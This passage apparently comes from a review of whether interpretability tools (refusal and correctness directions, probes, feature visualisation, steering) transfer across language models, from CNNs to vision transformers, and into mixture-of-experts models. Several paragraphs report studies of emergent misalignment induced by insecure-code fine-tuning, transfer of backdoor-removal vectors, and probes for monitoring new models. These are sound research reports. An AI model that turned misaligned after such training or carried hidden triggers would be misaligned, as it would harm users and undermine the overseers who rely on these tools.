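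Researchers had transferred steering vectors this way before. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reported that simple linear maps align concepts across models well enough to transfer steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained their maps on data from the task itself, which turned out to be important. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid pairwise maps by projecting every model's activations into one shared set of coordinates.

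### Results for 110 pairs of models

The largest test is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- a *refusal direction*, the average activation over 128 harmful requests minus the average over 128 harmless ones, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added;
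- a *correctness direction*, built from 50 labelled questions, which ranks the candidate answers to a question;
- a sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

For the first two, they measured recovery by dividing the carried tool's gain in refusal rate or accuracy by the gain from the target's own (*native*) tool. Refusal results cover 100 pairs because Mistral-7B rarely refuses anything and so has no native effect to recover.

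| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | Correctness recovery, ARC | Correctness recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts from the tool's own region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
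| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means the transferred direction ranked answers worse than the model's ordinary probabilities did.

Prompts from the tool's region are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool is used on. For the refusal direction, these are harmful and harmless requests. Sixteen of each were enough to raise refusal recovery to 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%. Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered as usual with the general map but refused with the better one.

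Model family and size made little difference to how well refusal transferred once the map had such prompts. Recovery was 102% both within and across families, and a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama worked on the 70-billion-parameter one, with 101% recovery. On ARC, transfer from the two smallest models was unreliable, with recovery ranging from −25% to 89% depending on the target model.

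Transferring a tool does not always save work. A refusal direction built in the target model from 16 requests of each kind recovers 97%, so the transferred direction is mainly evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. For sentiment, however, a probe transferred through a map with ten added unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

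All 11 models are dense transformers, so the 102% figure is not evidence about transfer to other architectures. Armstrong and colleagues did not try to transfer sparse autoencoder features or circuits.

### Why the choice of prompts matters so much

A map between two models can be fitted only along directions in which the source model's activations vary across the training prompts. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the squared deviations of those activations along direction $i$, taken over all prompts. Ridge regression multiplies the tool's component along that direction by $s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a component is multiplied by 0.99 if $s_i = 99$ and by 0 if $s_i = 0$. A tool with components $(0.6, 0.8)$ along two such directions therefore loses its larger component and becomes $(0.594, 0)$ before the map translates it.

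The *coverage score* is the share of the tool's length that survives,

$$c = \frac{\|\delta_S S_\lambda\|}{\|\delta_S\|}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X,$$

which is about 0.59 in this example. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies

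$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it is large when the true correspondence between the models shrinks this tool much more than other directions. For refusal, the general map has a coverage of 0.88, and adding the full set of task prompts raises it to 0.995. If $\kappa = 1$, the angle is at most about 28° at the first coverage and 6° at the second.

In the experiments, refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But for a given map, coverage does not predict which pairs of models will do well. Prompts on the right subject do not guarantee coverage either. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the general map recovered only 16% on ARC, because the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer and those 600 prompts had no answers.

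Coverage also explains why maps fitted on one domain failed on others in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026). The larger study reproduces this failure, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Maps fitted on a single domain scored 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the others, whereas one map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47 across them. Poor coverage may also explain some failures within a model family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), language steering for Bulgarian and English worked 31% of the time with the small Gemma model's own vector and 1% with one from the larger Gemma model. Languages more common in web text transferred better.

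Sadeghi and Becker's transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect, and here too some of the loss probably comes from the map. They built their maps from neutral text only, and the maps predicted activations much less well on the concept texts ($R^2$ of 0.13–0.47) than on neutral text (0.48–0.70).

The need for coverage limits what a developer can do with these maps, because the developer has to know in advance what sort of text a tool responds to. This is easy for refusal and harder for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen in the target model.

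### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026) obtained a much less favourable result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which can cause *emergent misalignment*, bad behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Syed then counted how many of 115 answers contained unwanted code or references to insecure code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction lowered that number by 21 to 51. Subtracting a direction mapped from another model lowered it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 model pairs and had almost no effect in the rest.

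In all six successful pairs, however, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that the mapped directions disrupt the target generally rather than specifically correcting its misalignment.

One reason is probably the strength of the steering. Random directions changed at most two answers when they were as long as Llama's own misalignment vector, but many when they were as long as the vectors mapped into Llama. The mapped vectors must therefore have pushed the model much harder than its own vector did. For each target model, Armstrong and colleagues instead compared all directions at the same strength, the smallest at which the model's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless requests.

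Syed's maps were probably also worse, because each was fitted on 115 prompts, with a fixed penalty, at the final layer. In Armstrong and colleagues' mapping study, cutting the training set from 5,400 prompts to 600 lowered $R^2$ from 0.47 to 0.27 in the middle of the network and from 0.34 to 0.03 at the final layer.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering transfer gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, but Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal. Agarwal's measure is also coarse because, according to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), it counts how often steering has an effect, not how large the effect is. Across 20 ordered pairs of five models, carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the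 time and native ones 68.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

These differences leave open whether the kind of behaviour affects transfer. The misalignment in Syed's study came from a short, separate fine-tuning of each model, and Armstrong and colleagues tested nothing similar. A well-covered map might transfer a direction for misalignment, or the four models might have learned the behaviour in ways that don't correspond.

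### Do models converge on the same representations?

One explanation for why simple maps work is that models trained on different data and for different objectives converge on a shared representation of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this convergence in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Much of the evidence for it uses *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. CKA is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

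Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that such similarity is less informative than it seems. They compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems and divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process input should transfer, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

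They also found that untrained models resembled one another more than trained ones did (0.864 versus 0.612), so much of the similarity could come from the shared transformer design. The models were more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved, although the opposite was true for mathematics.

The sharp drop in late layers is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Armstrong and colleagues found CKA of 0.84 at mid-depth, 0.85 at nine-tenths of the depth and 0.76 in the final block. They compared layers at fixed depths, scaled activations to equal length and used a wider range of prompts, and any of these choices could have raised CKA. But Usama and Chang also report 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. Their 0.274 may depend on how they divided the layers, so it is weak grounds for ruling out transfer in the second half of a network. Armstrong and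 colleagues' correctness and sentiment tools also worked at three-quarters of the depth.

The two papers conflict less on correctness than they appear to. Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that best predicted a correct answer, and only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness direction only to rank answers, not to steer the model. Correctness can be readable in the same way across models even if that information has little effect on their answers.

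Findings about individual attention heads may be more fragile. In *multi-head attention*, each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share them. Usama and Chang switched off one head at a time in six small models and recorded how many of 30 correct answers changed. Switching off the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models listed as multi-head and 20% in the two listed as grouped-query. If this holds, even a modest change within the dense transformer alters how much a single head matters. But the evidence is thin, and the paper lists two Qwen2.5 models as multi-head although that family appears to use grouped-query attention. Moving them to the grouped-query group would widen its range to 20% to 63% and remove most of the contrast.

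### A comparison that already crosses architectures

Sadeghi and Becker's experiments include two dense transformers with standard attention throughout, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in place of standard attention in three of every four layers, according to Qwen's model card. The published figures therefore allow a rough comparison between the two designs.

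Between Llama and Gemma, imported probes recovered 89% on average and imported steering vectors 62%. In pairs involving Qwen, the averages were 88% and 69%. Replacing most of the attention layers, as Qwen does, therefore caused no measurable loss beyond the usual loss between models. This is far from conclusive, because it covers only three models and two concepts. All three models also have a single residual stream, which is the part of the network that the map connects.

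## What happened to vision tools when transformers replaced convolutional networks?

Computer vision has already gone through a larger change of architecture than any that language models have faced so far. Through the 2010s, most vision models were *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), and researchers built many tools for interpreting them. In October 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the *vision transformer* (ViT), which has since become a dominant design. What happened to the older tools is the best available precedent for how a toolkit fares when the architecture changes.

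### The convolutional toolkit

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, and its outputs form a grid called a *channel* or feature map. If $w_k$ is filter $k$ and $x_{ij}$ is the part of the layer's input around position $(i,j)$, the channel's value there is

$$A^k_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x_{ij} + b_k).$$

The grid keeps the layout of the image, so a high value at the top left means the filter detected its pattern there. ReLU also acts on each channel separately, which gives the network a *privileged basis*, meaning that single channels are natural units to study. Without such a non-linearity, rotating the coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the computation unchanged, so no single coordinate would be special.

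The main tools relied on one or both of these properties. *Feature visualisation* starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one channel's activation, so that the final image shows what the channel responds to. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compares each channel's grid with images in which people have labelled every pixel, and names the channel after the concept it overlaps most. Grad-CAM, published by Selvaraju and colleagues in the same year, produces a heat map of the evidence for a class $c$. It weights each channel by how much the class score $y_c$ depends on it:

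$$M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{mean}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The most ambitious work was the Circuits programme. *Zoom in* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) based it on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect those features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. The programme focused on InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the programme's catalogue of the first five layers runs from raw pixels up to curves, eyes and crude detectors for small heads.

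*Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in one early layer that each respond most strongly to curves of a particular orientation and together cover all orientations. Their responses do not depend on brightness, texture or colour. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out the neurons' algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network of their own.

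### Heat maps

A ViT cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token. It adds a *CLS token*, whose final vector goes to the classifier. Its layers work much like those of the language transformers described earlier, except that every patch can attend to every other.

In a vision transformer whose classifier uses only the CLS token, the gradient at every patch is zero after the last layer, so Grad-CAM fails at the most obvious place to apply it. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) found that the best substitute was the attention weights from the CLS token to the patches in the last attention layer.

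*Relevance propagation*, another way to make heat maps, had a different problem. It passes the class score backwards through the network, and each layer divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a residual connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1. If this sum has relevance 1, the inputs receive relevance 101 and −100. The total is still 1, but the parts are a hundred times larger, and many such layers make the numbers unstable. CNNs with ReLU avoid much of this because their activations are never negative. Attention multiplies two activation matrices together, which can also change the total relevance.

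Chefer and colleagues rescaled the shares so that neither part can exceed the total. In the example, both inputs would get about 0.5. For each block $b$ they then multiplied the relevance $R_b$ of the attention weights by the gradient $\nabla A_b$, kept the positive values and averaged over heads:

$$\bar{A}_b = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}(\nabla A_b \odot R_b)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_1\bar{A}_2\cdots\bar{A}_B.$$

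The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual connection, and the CLS row of $C$ is the heat map. *Attention rollout*, an earlier method, multiplies the attention weights themselves in this way, so it gives the same map for every class.

| Method on ViT-base | Overlap with the labelled object (higher is better) | Accuracy as the most relevant pixels are masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
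| Relevance propagation, unmodified | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 34.1 |
| Raw attention | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 20.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 62.0 | 17.0 |

A map that covers the whole object scores well on the overlap test, even if the model used only part of the object. Masking pixels is closer to a causal test, and there the new method beats rollout by only three points. Chefer and colleagues didn't run a CNN for comparison, so we can't tell from their scores how much worse Grad-CAM performs on transformers than on CNNs. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM and rollout maps on ViTs as noisy or diffuse, with both dogs in a picture highlighted when the model predicts only one.

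### Feature visualisation

Getting feature visualisation to work on transformers took longer. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues published one approach in *Vision Transformer Visualization* (October 2022). In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (December 2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues found that the results depended on which part of the network they targeted. Optimising images for the keys, queries and values inside attention produced high-frequency noise, but targeting the MLP just after its non-linear function produced recognisable textures and objects. They then visualised features in 38 models.

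They attribute the difference to the MLP's extra dimensions. The MLP expands each patch's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, so each number may not have to represent several concepts. However, the MLP's middle layer also applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, as ReLU does in a CNN. This gives the layer a privileged basis, which may be why the method worked there. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

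In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced another part of the problem to how researchers represented the image. The standard method from 2017 describes an image as a sum of waves and boosts the low frequencies. On a ViT, high frequencies still appeared and made the result unreadable. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. It also needs two random image transformations instead of the old method's dozen or so.

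Fel and colleagues tested the images by showing them to other classifiers. EfficientNet recognised the intended class in 63% of the MACO images made from a ViT and 25% of those made with the old method. For images made from ResNetV2, a deep CNN, the figures were 82% and 21%. Since the old method also failed on a modern convolutional network, attention can't be the whole reason it failed on ViTs. Fel and colleagues suspect that network depth is responsible.

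These repairs have drawbacks. One of Ghiasi and colleagues' steps adds strong random noise to the image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that this amounts to searching at random for an image that activates the unit, and they report that without the noise the images become unintelligible again. MACO's developers acknowledge that it could hide a feature that responds to frequencies rare in photographs.

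The visualisations did show that some findings transfer. In ViTs as in CNNs, early layers respond to edges and textures and late layers to whole objects. Activations also keep their spatial position, so a feature that responds to gravel activates on the gravel patches and not on the lizard among them. Network Dissection relies on this, so it should work on these units in most layers. The last layer is an exception because it mixes the patches together, so a heat map taken after it gives little information about location. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier to single patches, it was right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% with the CLS token.

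### Are newer models harder to read?

A repaired tool may give clean images that still don't help anyone understand the network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested with people whether such images help. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN with 89 million, and chose 84 units at random from each.

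For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic feature visualisations. At least 63 people who passed attention checks took part for each model and condition, and the data set has 76,000 valid responses.

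With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The ViT and ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the set, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every model tested with both. The researchers did not test visualisations on ViTs because they found no method they trusted.

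The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. In a follow-up on two convolutional ResNet-50s, the researchers drew the images from the 99th percentile instead, and scores fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images.

Fel and colleagues found a clearer difference between architectures. They asked 174 participants to predict which of two partly covered copies of an image would activate an output unit more, and ViT units were significantly harder to understand than those of two CNNs. MACO images helped participants, while the older visualisations were not significantly better than none. But ConvNeXt also did poorly in the larger study, so it isn't clear that attention causes the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that their test assumes one feature per unit. If ViTs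 spread features over many units, the test would miss features that another method could find.

### Artefact tokens and registers

The move to ViTs also gave researchers a tool that CNNs did not have. The attention maps of DINO, a model that Meta trained without labels, outlined objects so well that researchers used them to find objects in unlabelled images. This method stopped working with DINO's successor, DINOv2.

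Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that the cause was a few tokens whose vectors were about ten times longer than the rest. These outlier tokens made up 2.4% of tokens in the largest DINOv2 model and mostly sat on plain background. A linear probe recovered a normal token's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. However, a classifier trained on outlier tokens, one per image, identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network overwrites uninformative patches and uses them to store information about the whole image.

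They therefore gave the model extra blank tokens, called *registers*, and discarded them at the output. The long patch tokens disappeared and the maps became smooth. On one benchmark, the success rate of LOST, a method for finding objects, rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2. It fell slightly with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

Registers required retraining the model until *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed how to avoid it. In OpenCLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons that produce the long vectors. They added one blank token, copied these neurons' highest activation into it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The artefacts moved out of the image, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off entirely lowered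 accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs this storage somewhere.

The same edit can steer CLIP's image encoder. A *typographic attack* puts misleading text in a picture so that the model classifies the text instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors onto the text, which erased the text's local content, and they report that this improved robustness by 43%.

The explanation for the artefact tokens is still disputed. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that studies disagree about whether these tokens hold global information or none, and that some have unusually short vectors. The rule for finding artefacts also does not transfer between models without adjustment. Darcet and colleagues used a cutoff of 150 for vector length in DINOv2, while Jiang and colleagues used 75 in OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead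 takes the longest 2% of vectors in each model, which adapts to any scale but labels some tokens as outliers even in a model without artefacts.

Vision researchers took on this problem when they adopted transformers. It is closely related to attention sinks in language models.

### From neurons to learned features

Vision researchers also adopted tools developed for language models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people interpreted features from every layer of a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, using a display modeled on those for language-model features. The display shows both the patch that activates a feature most and the whole image. One feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Other features respond to edges, curves and soft textures, as channels in CNNs do, which supports Olah and colleagues' claim that features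 recur across models.

CLIP places images and captions in one shared space, so researchers can also adapt direct logit attribution to images by using captions in place of vocabulary tokens. They can then describe an attention head by the captions whose embeddings point in the same direction as its output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt introduced this text-based decomposition in 2023, and no tool for convolutional networks did the same job.

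Researchers also learned more about InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, by applying the newer tools to it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on its early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. Earlier researchers had missed them because they examined one neuron at a time. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used the same kind of tool to study how the network's parallel branches specialize.

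Curve orientations form a circle, so a tool that looks for single directions needs many features to cover them, each responding to one arc. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead used a method that lets one feature occupy several dimensions, and a single such feature captured the whole circle. On this account, both the neurons and Gorton's additional detectors would be parts of that one feature. Comparing architectures by counting their curve features is therefore risky, because the count depends partly on the tool.

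### How good is the precedent?

The change did not make the earlier work useless, but it delayed some of it considerably.

| What researchers wanted to carry over | First result on ViTs | Delay after October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Class heat maps | December 2020 | 2 months |
| Feature visualisation | October 2022; MACO in June 2023 | 2 years; 2 years 8 months |
| The finding that layers progress from edges to objects | December 2022 | 2 years 2 months |
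| Clean attention maps in large models | September 2023 with retraining; June 2025 without | 2 years 11 months; 4 years 8 months |

Researchers had to fix the methods before they worked on ViTs. Several findings about features also held in ViTs, but there is weaker evidence that findings about circuits do. ViTs have curve features, but may not compute them with the algorithm Cammarata and colleagues found in InceptionV1, whose filters have no direct counterpart in attention.

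The finished catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons did not transfer at all. This is little evidence about transformers, because retraining InceptionV1 would also have made the catalogue's numbering useless. Channel numbers are as arbitrary as the stream numbers in an mHC model. The catalogue's lasting value was as a list of things to look for.

Other failures that seem to result from the new architecture also have other possible explanations. The standard feature visualisations also failed on deep CNNs. Attention maps were clean in DINO but poor in DINOv2, although both are ViTs. The artefacts in DINOv2 appeared only in the three largest model sizes and only after a third of training. Scale and training can break a tool without any change of architecture, so the delays in the table are an upper estimate of the delay caused by the switch to attention.

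The switch was more drastic than most recent changes in language models. It replaced the operation that moves information across the image, the units that researchers studied and the part of the network that feeds the classifier. By contrast, Qwen3.5's move to mostly linear attention kept the tokens and the single residual stream, and caused no measurable extra loss in transfer. If only the size of the change mattered, the vision precedent would overstate how badly tools transfer to such models.

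In another respect, the vision case is too optimistic. Vision researchers moved to an architecture that language researchers were already studying, so they could borrow sparse autoencoders and the idea of a residual stream. If language models moved from the transformer to a new architecture, researchers would have no such tools to borrow. Delays would also matter more, because a developer who wants to monitor a new language model with a probe needs the probe to work before release, whereas an image classifier can be used for two years without a good visualisation method.

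## Do the tools work on mixture-of-experts models?

Many large language models use a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) architecture, which is a smaller change than the entirely new architecture vision researchers had to deal with. An MoE model replaces the single MLP in most or all of its layers with many separate MLPs, called *experts*, and runs only a few of them for each token. It keeps the tokens, attention heads and residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) write in *The Expert Strikes Back* that MoE has become the dominant way to scale up language models. The sparsely gated layer behind these models dates from 2017. Mixtral, an open model that several of the studies below use, came out in December 2023, and steering methods made specifically for MoE models appeared in 2025.

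### How an expert layer works

Let $h$ be the vector that reaches the layer at one token position. The *router* is a matrix $R$ with one row per expert. In the notation of Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, the layer computes

$$z = Rh, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z), \qquad S = \text{TopK}(p, k), \qquad m = \sum_{e \in S} p_e f_e(h).$$

The dot product of each row with $h$ gives that expert's score, or *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into weights. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, runs them on $h$, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. The sum $m$ goes into the residual stream, as an MLP's output would. Some models also rescale the chosen weights so they add up to one.

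For each token, Mixtral runs two of the eight experts in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of 128, so it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six of 64, plus two *shared experts* that run for every token.

Methods that only read the residual stream, such as probes and lenses, transfer to MoE models almost unchanged because they attach to the stream in the same way. Direct logit attribution becomes more detailed, because $m$ is a sum in which each expert's contribution to a token's score is a separate term. Herbst and colleagues applied the standard logit lens and standard direct logit attribution to MoE models.

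### When a patch changes the route

Tools that change activations are harder to adapt. Every router computes its logits from the residual stream, so a patch or a steering vector can change which experts run at the layer where it is applied and at every later layer. Barez and colleagues point out that this confounds activation patching, because the change in the output combines the effects of the new activation and the new experts.

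Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher logit, at full weight. Expert 1's logit is the first number in the vector at a given position, and expert 2's is the second. If the vector is $h = (1.0, 0.9, 0)$, expert 1 runs. Adding the steering vector $(0, 0.2, 0.5)$ changes it to $(1.0, 1.1, 0.5)$, so expert 2 runs instead.

Whether that matters depends on what the experts do. Say that expert 1 raises the score of the desired answer by twice the third number, while expert 2 lowers it by the third number. Before steering, the layer contributes 0. With expert 1 still in place, steering would have contributed $+1.0$, but with expert 2 it contributes $-0.5$. Writing $y(h, S)$ for the output when the experts in $S$ process $h$, the total effect splits into two parts:

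$$y(h', S') - y(h, S) = \underbrace{y(h', S) - y(h, S)}_{\text{direct: } +1.0} + \underbrace{y(h', S') - y(h', S)}_{\text{routing: } -1.5}.$$

A researcher can measure the direct part by freezing the choice of experts from the original run. This leaves out something the real model would do, as it did when Peng and colleagues froze the mixers of their mHC model. The split also depends on the order of the steps, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the effect was due to routing. If the researcher switches the expert first and then changes the activation, the routing part is 0 and the direct part is $-0.5$.

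Steering strength also becomes harder to set. At 0.4 times the vector above, expert 1 still runs and the desired answer gains 0.4. At 0.6 times, expert 2 runs instead and the answer loses 0.3. In a dense model, a slightly stronger push usually has a slightly stronger effect, but here it can reverse the sign of the effect. Real models that run eight experts at once are probably less abrupt than this example, since a small push would typically replace only the expert with the lowest weight.

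The number of experts also complicates circuit analysis. Barez and colleagues note that current models have from eight to 256 or more experts per layer, which enlarges the space a circuit search must cover. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model of the same depth has 48 MLPs. Each token uses two experts in a Mixtral layer, which allows 28 combinations, and eight in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion.

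Sparse routing makes a single prompt easier to analyse, because experts that did not run contributed nothing and the researcher can leave them out. But on another prompt the model may produce the same behaviour through different experts, and an intervention may activate experts that the map does not contain.

### Steering without changing the route

If the router causes the trouble, one remedy is to remove the part of the steering vector that affects the router. In the example, the router uses only the first two numbers of the activation. Setting the first two numbers of the steering vector to zero gives $(0, 0, 0.5)$, and the steered activation becomes $(1.0, 0.9, 0.5)$. The logits stay at 1.0 and 0.9, so expert 1 runs and the desired answer gains the full 1.0.

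The general version is a *null-space projection*. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $R$. Then

$$\Pi = I - QQ^\top, \qquad h' = h + \Pi u, \qquad Rh' = Rh,$$

so the steering vector $u$ loses everything that would change a logit and keeps the rest. This works because the router is a plain matrix.

A router can respond to at most as many dimensions as it has experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts and, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. At least 1,920 of those dimensions therefore have no effect on any given router, and removing the directions that the router uses would shorten a random vector by only about 3%. A real steering vector could lose far more if the behaviour it controls lies along those directions. The remedy also depends on having fewer experts than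 dimensions. In a layer with 768 experts and a 768-dimensional residual stream, the projection could leave nothing of the vector.

Zhang and colleagues built their method, RARE, on this projection in August 2026. The projection protects the router only at the layer where the vector enters, since later layers can turn the invisible part into something their own routers respond to. RARE therefore runs the model once without steering, stores the activation $h^0$ at each protected layer, and corrects the steered run to

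$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + \Pi(h' - h^0).$$

This restores the original logits and keeps the rest of the change. RARE is a heavier intervention than an ordinary steering vector. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it adds vectors at 30 of the 48 layers, corrects the routing at 37, and requires the unsteered run as a reference.

The argument for leaving the routing unchanged is that it seems to depend mainly on the subject of the text and much less on how the model is about to behave. Zhang and colleagues compared routing for coding and translation requests, with and without a prefix meant to make the model refuse, using a divergence that is 0 when the routing is identical. The prefix changed the routing of the request's own tokens by 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, whereas the difference between coding and translation was 0.41. This suggests that a behaviour can change without a change of experts, though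 Zhang and colleagues add that some experts may still be tied to particular behaviours.

RARE was tested on six open MoE models, with several ways of constructing the vector. TruthfulQA accuracy is the share of 200 questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to any false one. CounterFact tests whether the vector can replace a fact with a false alternative.

| Steering method, average of six models | TruthfulQA accuracy | CounterFact: edits that worked | CounterFact: neighbouring facts kept |
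|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| Representation engineering, no projection | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE, difference of means | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE, probe-like direction | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| RARE, direction adjusted for the spread of both classes | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The standard method, representation engineering, hardly improved truthfulness on these models, but every version of RARE improved it. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from protecting the router, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for the same vector without the projection on these two tasks. The choice of vector clearly matters a lot, since RARE gained 5.5 points on TruthfulQA with the simplest recipe for the vector and 17.6 with the best.

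If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The last column shows that after RARE's most effective edits, the original answer to such neighbouring questions remained more likely than the new one only 22.9% of the time. The vector seems to push the model towards the word "Rome" in general rather than edit the one fact.

The probe-like direction in the table, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, did better than the plain difference of means on both tasks, whereas Sadeghi and Becker found it worse for steering. The two results need not conflict, because each of RARE's recipes ran at its own strength and both of RARE's tasks compare the probabilities of given answers instead of judging text that the model writes. The question deserves a direct test on MoE models.

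Zhang and colleagues suggest, with little support from their own results, that shared experts might make ordinary steering safer because they run whatever the router does. They base this on representation engineering working relatively well on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of the six models with shared experts. But on CounterFact, the method gained 23 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 25 on Phi-mini-MoE, which has no shared experts. On TruthfulQA, it gained nothing on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

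### Steering by choosing experts

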